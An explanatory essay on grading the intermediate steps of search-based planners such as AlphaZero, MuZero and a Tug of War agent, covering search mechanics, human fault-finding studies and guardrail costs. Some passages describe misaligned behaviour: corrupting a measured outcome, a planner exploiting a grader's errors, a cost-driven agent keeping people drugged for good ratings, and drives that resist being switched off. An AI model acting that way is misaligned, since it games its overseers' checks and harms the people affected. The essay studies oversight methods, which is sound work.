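# Supervising the Intermediate Steps of Planning Agents That Do Not Reason in Language

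## How AlphaZero and MuZero plan, and what process-based supervision requires

Process-based supervision trains or checks an AI system by giving feedback on the steps it takes to reach a result, while outcome-based supervision gives feedback only on the result. Researchers have mostly tried process-based supervision on language models, which write out their reasoning in sentences that a grader (a person, another model or a program) can evaluate one at a time. Many planning agents don't write out their reasoning. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, chooses moves using a search tree, a record of the positions and actions it examined before acting. Its successor MuZero searches through states that a learned model generates, and some neural networks may plan inside their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Researchers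 don't yet know whether these forms of planning contain steps that a grader could evaluate, or what an agent would learn from the feedback.

Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, commented for DeepMind (2018) that some of AlphaZero's moves go against shogi theory. The program moves its king to the centre of the board, where a human player would think it in danger, and still keeps control of the game. An overseer trying to decide whether one such king move came from sound planning would learn very little from the result of the game, since a bad move can win against an opponent who misses the refutation. The search tree seems more promising, but an overseer with a complete record of it might still not know what counts as a step or what would make a step good. The record would also be large. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement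 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examines about 40 thousand shogi positions a second, or about 2.4 million in the minute it was allowed for each move in its matches.

### Process-based and outcome-based systems

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, arrange machine learning systems along a spectrum. At one end are process-based systems, whose designers break a task into parts that people can understand and check each step of the reasoning directly. At the other end are outcome-based systems, which designers optimise end to end. This means that a single error signal, computed from the final result, adjusts every part of the system at once, without anyone separately checking what each part does.

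Their working example is a literature review on whether iron supplements will help or hurt someone. A process-based system would clarify the question, list candidate papers, and check whether each paper studied similar people, was a randomised trial, and had a tolerable risk of bias. It would then discard the papers that fail and synthesise the rest. This approach is attractive because a grader can mark any one of these answers without knowing whether iron supplements work. Similarly, engineers had no earlier telescope like the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they trusted its deployment plan because they understood the plan and the modules.

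Ought gives two reasons for wanting more systems like this. Some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. And when a system optimises a measured outcome, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the job, a danger that grows with the system's ability. Most real systems would fall somewhere in the middle of the spectrum. A business adviser, for instance, could imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and use predicted long-term returns only to choose among options that look equally good.

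The same essay describes MuZero as an outcome-based architecture, even though it has separate components, including one labelled "dynamics" that looks like a model of the world. Training adjusts all the components together to predict what is useful for choosing actions, so they need not capture dynamics or states that a person could interpret.

One fair objection to process-based supervision is that the same supervision can look process-based or outcome-based, depending on the level of detail. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* gives the example of an AI that must find a cheaper way to build lidar for cars. It thinks, prints a step, thinks again, prints a sub-step, and so on, while auditors check some of the printouts. The printouts together look like a process, but each one is also the outcome of the hidden thinking before it. The essay comes close to calling the label a shell game.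 The objection is right that every grader stops at some level of detail, below which the system does whatever produces good marks. Stuhlmüller and Byun's answer is to keep the hidden stretches short by limiting both the amount of black-box computation and the amount of intermediate state that nobody can interpret. (Holden Karnofsky uses “process-based supervision” for a looser scheme, in which the system may think unread for hours as long as it has no internet access or human contact during that time. Auditors grade a small fraction of its proposed actions before anyone carries them out, and the rest go ahead ungraded.) For a planning agent, then, it matters how much happens between one visible number and the next.

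### Four conditions for a gradeable step

Four conditions follow from Ought's definition. A step is gradeable if a grader can read it, the grader can judge it, the step affects the decision, and these three conditions stay true under training.

Reading a step means stating its content in terms that do not depend on the system's internal encoding. "This trial was randomised" is readable, and so is a chess position in AlphaZero's tree, because it is an arrangement of pieces that the rules could produce. A list of several thousand numbers is unreadable without an explanation of what they represent.

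To judge a step, and not just read it, the grader needs a standard that doesn't depend on the eventual outcome. Anyone who knows the rules can read a chess position fifteen moves deep in a search tree, but there may be no human player who can tell whether the program was right to rate it +0.3. The comparison with literature reviews is weaker here, because Ought's sub-questions are easier than the question they help answer, while a sub-position in chess is often about as hard to judge as the position above it.

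A step affects the decision if changing it could change the action. The steps in the iron example meet this condition almost automatically, because the answer to each sub-question is used to answer the next. But a program could also choose a move and then write a fluent commentary on it. The commentary would be easy to read and judge, but grading it would not show how the program chose the move. Conversely, a single activation deep in a network may determine the move but be meaningless to anyone who inspects it.

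The requirement about training comes from an objection that Stuhlmüller and Byun raise to process-based supervision, which they advocate. If designers start with a sensible decomposition but then use gradient descent to improve the whole system on one overall metric, the metric goes up, and the components drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret them in isolation. Training on the grades themselves also favours whatever the grader marks highly, including mistakes. So a step that meets the other conditions when inspected may fail them after more training.

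### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero took its search from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the search most fully in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It uses one neural network. Given a position s, the network returns a policy prior, which is a probability for each move, and a value estimate, which is a single number predicting the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With the search switched off, the network alone chooses the moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which studies how AlphaZero's play develops, points out that changes in the program's behaviour are then changes in the prior.

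The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each edge represents an action a from a position s and stores four numbers: the prior P(s,a), the visit count N(s,a), the total W(s,a) of the values found below that edge, and their mean Q(s,a). Each simulation goes down the tree to a new node, then updates the counts and values on the way back.

Going down is selection. At each node the search takes the action with the highest score under this rule:

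Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum runs over all actions b from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The left-hand term favours actions that have done well so far. The right-hand term favours actions that the network rated highly in advance and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search takes the action. As visits accumulate, the mean value replaces the prior as the dominant influence.

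Selection stops when it reaches a leaf, a node that the search has not yet expanded. Expansion adds the leaf's outgoing edges, each with a visit count of zero, a mean value of zero and a prior from the network. The same network call also returns a value estimate for the leaf, which serves as the result of the simulation. Backup then moves up the path, adding one to each edge's visit count and updating its mean value with the estimate. In a two-player game, the estimate's sign flips at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

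After a fixed number of simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. In matches it plays the most visited move, and in training it samples moves in proportion to their counts. Visit counts are more reliable than mean values because an action can have a high mean after a single overestimate, but it accumulates many visits only if the search keeps returning to it.

Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero plays random games to the end, though the name "Monte Carlo tree search" suggests it. Earlier versions of AlphaGo did play out fast games from the leaf and combined the results with the value network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero and its successors dropped these playouts. Playouts score a leaf by tallying finished games, which an overseer could replay. Without them, the score comes from a single pass through a deep network, which in the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero has 39 layers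 plus three more for the value. An overseer can inspect the search between evaluations, but not how the network arrives at each score.

Other design details also affect what a grader would find in the search record. During training, the search mixes random noise into the priors at the root (with a quarter of the weight in AlphaGo Zero) so that every move has some chance of a visit. A grader who did not know this might mistake a visit to a poor move for bad planning. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps only the part of the tree below the move it played, so the rejected alternatives are lost unless someone saves them. AlphaZero averages the values in a subtree, while conventional chess engines carry up the value of the line in which each side plays its best moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, while the conventional method carries the largest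 errors to the root. Averaging also means that a single evaluation usually has only a small effect on how the search rates a move.

AlphaZero's search is small by the standards of chess programs. It examines about 80 thousand positions a second (DeepMind later gave 60 thousand), against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat. It can play well with so few because its network directs the search towards a few promising lines. The search still makes the program much stronger than the network alone, at least in Go. In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran with the larger AlphaGo Zero network, the network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

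### AlphaZero's training targets

AlphaZero learns entirely from games against itself. In each position it runs 800 simulations, plays a move, and stores the position together with the distribution of visits at the root, written π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value estimate v towards the game result. The middle term pulls the policy prior p towards the visit distribution, so the network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing large, and its c is not the exploration constant used in the search. A better network makes the next round of searches stronger, which gives the network better targets. In chess, this training took 44 million games and nine hours.

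Nobody grades the search that produces the policy target, although the target resembles feedback on steps because the network gets a new one at every move of the game. The only information from outside the program is the rules of the game, including the rule that determines who won. No term in the loss refers directly to any node below the root. If the search badly misjudges a position six moves down, the error affects the loss only through the root's visit counts, or later, if that position comes up in a real game.

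### What MuZero replaces

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game during search to determine which position follows from a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) replaces these rules with learned functions, so that the same method can also play 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

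MuZero trains three functions together as one network. The representation function turns the observations so far (recent boards or screen images) into a latent state, a block of numbers that serves as the root of the search tree. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. Applying the dynamics function repeatedly along a sequence of actions is called unrolling.

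MuZero searches in almost the same way as AlphaZero. It selects moves by nearly the same rule, with the exploration constant set at 1.25 plus a term that stays tiny until visit counts reach the thousands. It rescales mean values to run from 0 to 1, because an Atari score has no natural limit, and its backup adds up predicted rewards along the path as well as the value at the leaf. The main difference is in the nodes. In chess, each node in AlphaZero's tree is a board position, while each node in MuZero's is an 8 by 8 by 256 array of numbers. MuZero's tree may contain nodes that match no legal position, because it checks which moves are legal only at the root and can search past the end of a game. Below the root, it relies on the network having learned not to propose moves that never occur.

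The word "rollout" has two meanings. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses it for a sequence that a model simulates, and reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of real interactions. MuZero's search consists of rollouts in this sense, but it does not use rollouts in the older sense from computer Go, where the word means a quick game played to the end.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game, computes the latent state at its first position, and unrolls the model for five steps along the actions that the agent really took. At every step k, from 0 to 5, the loss compares three predictions with three targets:

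Σ [ reward loss(u, r) + value loss(z, v) + policy loss(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent observed, r is the reward it predicted, and v and p are the predicted value and policy. As before, π is the distribution of visits from the search the agent ran at that point in the game. In board games, z is the final result, as in AlphaZero, and the reward term drops out. In Atari, where a game can last half an hour, z is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the value ten steps later, so the search supplies part of the value target as well as the policy target.

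The only other term in the loss is on parameter size. The loss does not require that the screen or board be recoverable from a latent state, or that the latent state correspond to the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the internal state has no meaning beyond its use in predicting rewards, values and policies. This design aims at value equivalence, where a model gets rewards and values right whether or not it represents anything else. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. But an overseer can no longer read the board position at each node, which was the one plainly readable part of AlphaZero's tree.

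### A tree small enough to check by hand

A search of five simulations shows the whole mechanism. The task has a single agent, so the signs of values don't flip. There are no intermediate rewards and no discount, and c is 1.25. The example omits MuZero's rescaling of values. At the root, the network estimates a value of 0.1 and assigns priors of 0.7 to action A and 0.3 to action B. Unvisited actions have a mean value of zero. "A" and "B" also name the nodes the two actions lead to.

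Before the first simulation every visit count is zero, so the exploration term is zero and both actions score nothing. The tie goes to A, the action with the higher prior. The network evaluates node A at 0.2, and backup gives the edge one visit and a mean of 0.2. For the next simulation the sum of the visits is 1, and the scores are:

A: 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.64

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.38

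The search returns to A and continues to one of its children, where it finds a value of −0.6. This lowers the mean for A to (0.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.2. The rest of the search proceeds in the same way.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | New node | Its value | A after backup | B after backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 | 1 visit, mean 0.2 | 0 visits |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.38 | A's child | −0.6 | 2 visits, mean −0.2 | 0 visits |
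| 3 | 0.21 | 0.53 | B | 0.5 | 2 visits, mean −0.2 | 1 visit, mean 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.82 | B's child | 0.4 | 2 visits, mean −0.2 | 2 visits, mean 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | a further node below B | 0.3 | 2 visits, mean −0.2 | 3 visits, mean 0.4 |

B finishes with three visits and A with two, so the agent plays B. Without the search, it would have played A, the move favored by the network's prior.

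This decision depended mostly on the network's value of −0.6 for the child of A. If that value had been above about 0.04, the third simulation would have gone back to A, and B would still have been unvisited. An overseer who wanted to check the decision should therefore examine the −0.6 closely. Grading the selections between evaluations is much less informative, because they follow from the formula. That leaves the network's five evaluations to grade. Each would come with a position that the overseer could set up and study in AlphaZero, but with a latent state in MuZero.

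In the same tree, little of this reaches the training signal. The policy target is the visit distribution, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so training will lower the prior on A from 0.7 towards 0.4. The policy term of the loss is 0.87 with the present prior and cannot go below 0.67 for this target. The value target depends on how the episode ends, whatever the search found. If the agent finally scores +1, the squared error on the root estimate of 0.1 is 0.81, and if it scores −1, the error is 1.21. The five values that the search backed up average 0.16, which is the search's value for the root. AlphaZero's loss does not use this average, but MuZero's loss for Atari would use it as part of the target for an earlier moment in the game. Neither loss includes the −0.6 as a separate term. It affects the visit counts by holding A to two visits, and in MuZero's Atari loss it also lowers the average.

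### Probes and activation patching

If a planner's states are blocks of numbers, or if the planning happens inside a network without a search tree, an overseer needs tools for reading activations.

A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact is known (whether a certain square is occupied, for example), records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier to predict the fact from them. The researcher then tests the classifier on new inputs. High accuracy means that the layer contains the information in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may also compute the fact itself from information that the network never combined. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes and by comparing the results with those of probes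 fitted to an untrained network. In terms of the four conditions, a probe is evidence that a step can be read, but not that the step affects the decision.

Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on a particular activation. The researcher takes two inputs that call for different outputs, such as two chess positions that differ by one pawn, where the pawn decides whether a sacrifice works. After running the network on both, the researcher runs it again on one of them with the chosen activation replaced by its value from the other run, and measures how much the probability of the sacrifice changes. A large change shows that the output depends on that activation for this pair of inputs. A small change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another part of the network may carry the same information and compensate. Patching doesn't show what the activation represents,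 so researchers often use a probe to form a hypothesis about that, then patch to check whether the output depends on the activation.

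## The case for grading the search tree

An overseer may not need probes or patching for a planner that keeps an explicit search tree. The tree already lists the actions the planner considered, the states it predicted would follow, and its estimate of how good each state was. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats these entries as reasoning steps. A person who could never follow a superhuman agent's whole decision might still notice that one prediction in it breaks the rules of the game. If an agent instead turns an observation straight into an action, an overseer can judge only the action, and few people can tell a bad action from a good one when the agent plays better than they do.

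The argument is especially clear for the agent in that study. A fixed procedure computes its action from the predictions and values in the tree, so if those were all correct, the agent would play perfectly. Any bad move must therefore come from an error in something the agent learned. Most such errors will appear in the tree as false entries. The exception is an error about which actions to leave out, which appears only as missing entries.

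### What a grade can attach to

A search tree has at least five parts that a grader could mark separately.

| Part of the tree | What the grader asks | Error the grade would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted transition | Could this action lead from this state to that one? | A learned model that breaks the rules |
| Leaf value | Is this position as good as the estimate? | Optimism or pessimism about a line of play |
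| Pruned alternative | Should the search have examined this action? | A good action dropped too early |
| Expected reply | Would a competent opponent do this? | A plan that relies on the opponent's mistake |
| Principal variation | Does the whole line make sense, and is it acceptable? | Contradictions between steps, or a good result reached by forbidden means |

Transitions are the easiest to grade because they can be checked against the rules, regardless of who wins. After the agent acts, the overseer can also compare the next state it predicted for that action with the real one. The predictions for every rejected action stay untested unless someone grades them.

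Leaf values are much harder to grade, for the reason given earlier about a chess position rated +0.3. Expected replies can be too weak, because in self-play programs the same network usually proposes moves for both sides. The search will tend to neglect a strong reply that the network underrates, so the plan will look safer than it is. A grader who knows the game could add the missing reply and have the program search it.

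Grades can also change what the agent does. In the five-simulation tree worked through earlier, the agent played B after finding values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 there. Suppose a grader objects to B and subtracts 1 from the value of every simulation that passes through it. The mean for B falls from 0.4 to −0.6, below the mean of −0.2 for A. Going by the means, the agent should now play A.

However, the agent chooses by visits, and B still has three visits to A's two. If the grader subtracts the penalty only after the search has finished, the agent needs to search again or choose by mean value. If the grader subtracts it during the search, the visits change too. The third simulation goes to B as before, but returns −0.5. On the fourth, B scores −0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √3 / 2 = −0.18, against 0.31 for A, so the search goes back to A. The fifth simulation also goes to A, whatever the fourth returns, because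 even a value of −1 would leave A with a score of −0.03, against −0.13 for B. A ends with four visits and B with one, so the agent plays A.

An objection to a single node has less effect. Backup averages the values found below an edge, so subtracting 1 from one leaf lowers the mean of an edge above it by 1 divided by that edge's visits (ignoring any discount). Penalizing one of the three nodes under B this way would lower B's mean from 0.4 to 0.07, still higher than A's. On an edge with 400 visits, the same penalty would lower the mean by 0.0025. In a minimax tree, each side takes its best option instead of averaging, so a single leaf can determine the value of the root. Whether correcting one node is worth a grader's time therefore depends on how the planner combines node values.

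### People looking for faults in a tree

Lam and colleagues tested the idea on Tug of War, a game they built inside StarCraft 2. Each player defends one base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings that produce marines, immortals or banelings. Each type of troop beats one of the others, and the troops march and fight on their own. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

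The agent resembles AlphaZero with a learned model of the game, except that a person can read the states in its tree. Each state lists the health of the bases, the buildings, the agent's money, and the number of troops of each type in four sections of each lane. At every decision, the agent keeps 20 of its own actions and 10 enemy replies to each, and predicts the state that would follow each pair. It repeats the process from each of those 200 states with 5 actions and 3 replies to each. The resulting 3,000 leaves are one minute of game time ahead. A learned function estimates the chance of winning from each leaf, and minimax passes these estimates back to the root.

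Five people spent about four hours in total searching the trees for faults. Three were the main developers of the software and two had designed the agent. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost, and soon gave up on the early rounds, where nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning. They focused instead on moments just before that estimate dropped suddenly, and on decisions where it differed sharply between actions.

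Several of the faults they found were impossible transitions. Damage to a base is permanent in Tug of War, but the agent predicted that a nearly destroyed base would recover some health in the next round. It predicted two enemy immortals in a lane where the enemy had no building that could produce them. It also predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane after two actions that affected only the top lane.

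The value estimates had faults too. In one tree, the agent predicted the loss of its own base, which should have ended the game, but then predicted another round with some chance of winning. This error led it to rate a losing action above a better one. In another tree, two nearly identical sequences led to nearly identical states, but the agent predicted it would win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

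The team then wrote a script to detect one of these faults. It searched every state in every tree from six lost games for bases that gained health, and found the error just before the defeat in four of them. In some cases the predicted gain was more than 10%. I find this the most useful result in the study for anyone who wants to supervise a planner, because a person had to notice the fault only once.

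The study has limits. The people who searched the tree for faults had built the agent, there was no comparison group, and nobody could count the faults they missed because there was no full list to check against.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, supplied that list and recruited 65 participants who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. All of them watched the same kind of agent lose a game of Tug of War and inspected the same trees at two decision points. The trees contained ten known bugs, five in the predicted transitions and five in the leaf values.

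Thirty-three participants, assigned by coin flip, followed a procedure called after-action review for AI, adapted from the US Army's post-training debriefings. They had to explain what the agent had done and why, say what they would change, and finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 could move around the tree as they liked and answered fewer questions.

| Measure (average per participant) | With the review | Without it |
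|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall for transition bugs | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall for leaf-value bugs | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision: share of reports that matched a bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review helped with each of the ten bugs and raised the odds of finding a given bug about sixfold. The participants who did well often checked whether the tree's figures were consistent. One noticed that a predicted state contained six marines when it should have had nine, and another noticed that a base's health was low in one state and full in a later one. In two earlier studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues also found that people could use such trees to prove some of the agent's predictions false.

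Even so, the better group missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most of its reports matched no known bug. The conditions partly explain this. Participants had at most 40 minutes for each decision, and the researchers told them that anything they thought was a problem counted as one. In other respects the task was easier than real oversight. Khanna and colleagues showed only a part of the tree that contained all ten bugs. They also exaggerated nine of the bugs, because pilot participants rarely found some of them at their natural size. Nobody without the review procedure found the tenth, a single missing marine.

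The bugs in both studies were also ones a person could identify from the rules, or by comparing one part of the tree with another. Khanna and colleagues used scripts to choose predictions that were objectively wrong. Neither study tested whether people can recognise a wrong but plausible leaf value in a position where the rules don't determine the right one. There is therefore modest evidence for human grading of transitions, and hardly any for human grading of strategic judgement.

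### Nodes that a program can check

In mathematics, a computer can grade proof steps without the fatigue and oversights of a human grader. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that looks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference. AlphaProof searches over proof states, each of which lists what the prover may assume and what it still has to show. An action is a proof step. Lean either rejects the step or carries it out and returns the next state.

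AlphaProof translated 80 million statements into Lean for its training data, according to Nature Asia (2025), and learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. That score would have earned a silver medal, but reaching it took several days of computation, according to the paper as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

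Lean checks whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps finish the proof. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Splitting the problem into even n and odd n is valid and nearly finishes the proof. Rewriting n² + n as n + n² is also valid but makes no progress, and a prover could swap the terms back and forth forever without Lean rejecting a step. Lean also lets a prover replace any goal with deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. This is sound, since a contradiction proves anything, but if the assumptions are consistent, the prover can never finish from there. A reward for valid steps would give all three the same score.

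Validity is still very useful in mathematics because a finished chain of valid steps is a proof, however strange the route. In chess, a sequence of legal moves can end in a win or a loss. Grading legality would also be useless on AlphaZero's tree because the rules generate every position in it. Such a grade is informative when a planner has learned a model that can be wrong and the grader can read the states it predicts. Both conditions held in Tug of War, but the states in MuZero's tree are latent, so a grader can't read them.

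### Guardrail costs on predicted states

Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who founded the company AMI Labs, wants to build a grader into the planner itself. He set out the architecture in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, presents a recent version. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action in a proposed sequence. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise predicted states that violate a safety constraint. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total, which one could write as:

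T(sₙ) + Σ G(sₖ)

T is the task cost of the final state sₙ, and G is the guardrail cost, summed over the predicted states sₖ on the way. The grader penalized B in the small tree in a similar way, but here a program applies the penalty to every plan before the agent acts. LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

The architecture also allows planning at several levels. In the lecture's example, a traveller in a New York office wants to reach Paris. The upper level plans to reduce the distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of getting to the airport, while the lower level works out how to get to the street and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails, so an overseer could constrain the upper-level plan without examining every lower-level action.

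This looks quite practical for some constraints. An engineer can write down a speed limit for a robot arm near a person, as long as the predicted state contains the arm's speed and the person's position. But LeCun's world models predict abstract representations that leave out details the model treats as irrelevant or unpredictable, and a guardrail can't penalise anything that has been left out.

The larger difficulty is deciding what the costs should be. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on the 2022 design's intrinsic cost, a fixed module that scores the agent's "discomfort" in real and predicted states. The 2022 paper suggests this module might include hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in human company. Byrnes argues that the first three would work against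 human control. For example, an agent with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to prevent anyone from refusing to charge it. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

Byrnes tries to fill in the missing details for the social drives. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and install it as part of the cost. An agent could then score almost perfectly by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they thank it for continuing the supply. Byrnes claims only that nobody has given a strong reason to think the agent wouldn't do something like this, not that it necessarily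 would.

Freezing the network doesn't help, because the planner still searches for whatever scores well. If the cost function gives some strange state an anomalously good score, a capable search will tend to find it. This applies to any automatic grader inside a search, even one much simpler than Byrnes imagines. A grader that is right about 99.9% of states may still be wrong about the plan the search selects, because the search selects partly for the grader's mistakes.

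Byrnes had to guess at the design, and the 2022 paper has the module score internal states rather than video frames. That seems to make the labelling harder, since people would first have to work out what the states represent. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture instead of defending it as it stands. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks exposed by recent security incidents with AI agents, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). His Brown slides include guardrail costs in the architecture but don't specify any. Byrnes's objection therefore still stands, though it is much weaker against a speed limit than against a cost for unkindness.

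### Thousands of nodes per move

A practical objection to grading a search tree is its size. The Tug of War agent predicts 3,200 states for each decision, and AlphaZero examines millions of positions for each move in a match. Lam and colleagues compare inspecting a tree without guidance to searching for a needle in a haystack.

Scripts remove much of this difficulty for faults that someone can describe in general terms, like a base that gains health. For other faults, an overseer could grade a random sample of nodes, which works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If 1% of the nodes contain a fault, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty node, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If only one node in 3,200 is faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of including it.

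A rare fault matters less in AlphaZero's tree, where one bad leaf among hundreds seldom changes the move. The overseer mostly needs to know whether the estimates below a move are too high or too low on average, and can find out by grading a sample of leaves. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 graded leaves give their average to within about 0.06. It is harder to find a grader who knows the right values.

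One leaf can decide the move in a minimax tree, but the overseer can ignore most of the others. The tree in Tug of War has 3,000 leaves. To confirm that the chosen action is worth at least its estimated value, a grader considers each of the 10 enemy replies, takes the agent's best follow-up, and checks the 3 enemy answers to it, for a total of 30 leaves. To confirm that a rejected action is worth no more than the chosen one, the grader needs only one damaging enemy reply and one good enemy answer to each of the agent's 5 follow-ups. That is 5 leaves for each of the 19 rejected actions, or 95 in all. If these 125 leaves have the right values, and the predicted states leading to them are right, no error in the other 2,875 can change the choice.

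Grading only the principal variation takes even less work. In Tug of War, the principal variation consists of two predicted states and one leaf value, and a grader who checked them would catch a plan that depended on an impossible recovery. But this grader would miss every error that led the agent to reject a better action. In the five-simulation tree, for example, the principal variation runs through B, but the estimate that decided the move, −0.6, belongs to a child of A.

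None of these methods cover actions that the search never examined. A Tug of War player can have tens of thousands of possible actions in a round, and the agent's ranking function discards all but 20 before the search begins. Khanna and colleagues point out that even they had no access to the discarded branches. An overseer who doubted the ranking would have to pick some of the discarded actions and run the model on them.

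Planners may also come to record fewer steps. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant of MuZero that learns to treat some sequences of actions as single moves. Its model predicts the state at the end of a sequence without computing the states in between, so the tree reaches further ahead with the same number of simulations. On 26 Atari games, with sequences of up to three actions, OptionZero averaged 1,054% of human performance, against 923% for MuZero. Designers who want the higher score therefore have a reason to skip intermediate states that a grader might want to check.

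## The case that search scores only restate outcomes

A sceptic can agree that people find impossible transitions in search trees and still doubt that the trees' scores measure anything except results. AlphaZero and MuZero learn their value estimates from game results or later rewards. Visit counts don't add independent information, because they follow from those estimates and from a prior trained to match earlier visit counts.

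The sceptic can accept that a value estimate is sometimes better than the final result, since it can give a bad move a low score even if the move later wins. But the estimate is still a prediction of the outcome. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery, and can reach the door in ten steps along a path or ten steps across a neighbour's flower bed. Both routes have the same value, so an overseer who wanted the robot to keep off the flowers couldn't tell from the values which route avoids them.

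A planner like MuZero may not even predict the damage. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a feature of the state never affects the value of any policy, a model can predict anything about that feature and still support optimal planning. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero is trained toward such a model, which could ignore whether the flowers are crushed.

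### Rewards for making progress

An overseer might reward the agent for each step that raises the values. This would be a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning, and a badly chosen one can ruin the agent's behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

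*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), reduces the problem to a row of positions where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it does best by never reaching the goal.

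Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives the agent this bonus for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The agent gains this bonus on the way out and loses it on the return trip. In Klassen's example, the agent still gains 2 for a step forward, but it now loses 4 for a step back. A round trip loses 2, as it did without any bonuses.

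Their theorem is that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Any rule for choosing actions that is optimal with the bonuses is also optimal without them, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each potential in the middle of the path enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These cancel, leaving only the two ends:

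Σ γᵏ (γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent starts in the same state whatever policy it follows, so −Φ(s₀) can't favour one policy over another. The other term requires some conditions:

- If the task continues forever, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded, so that the term shrinks to zero.
- If the task can end, the usual rule is to give every final state a potential of zero.
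- If there is no discounting, every policy must be certain to reach an end eventually.

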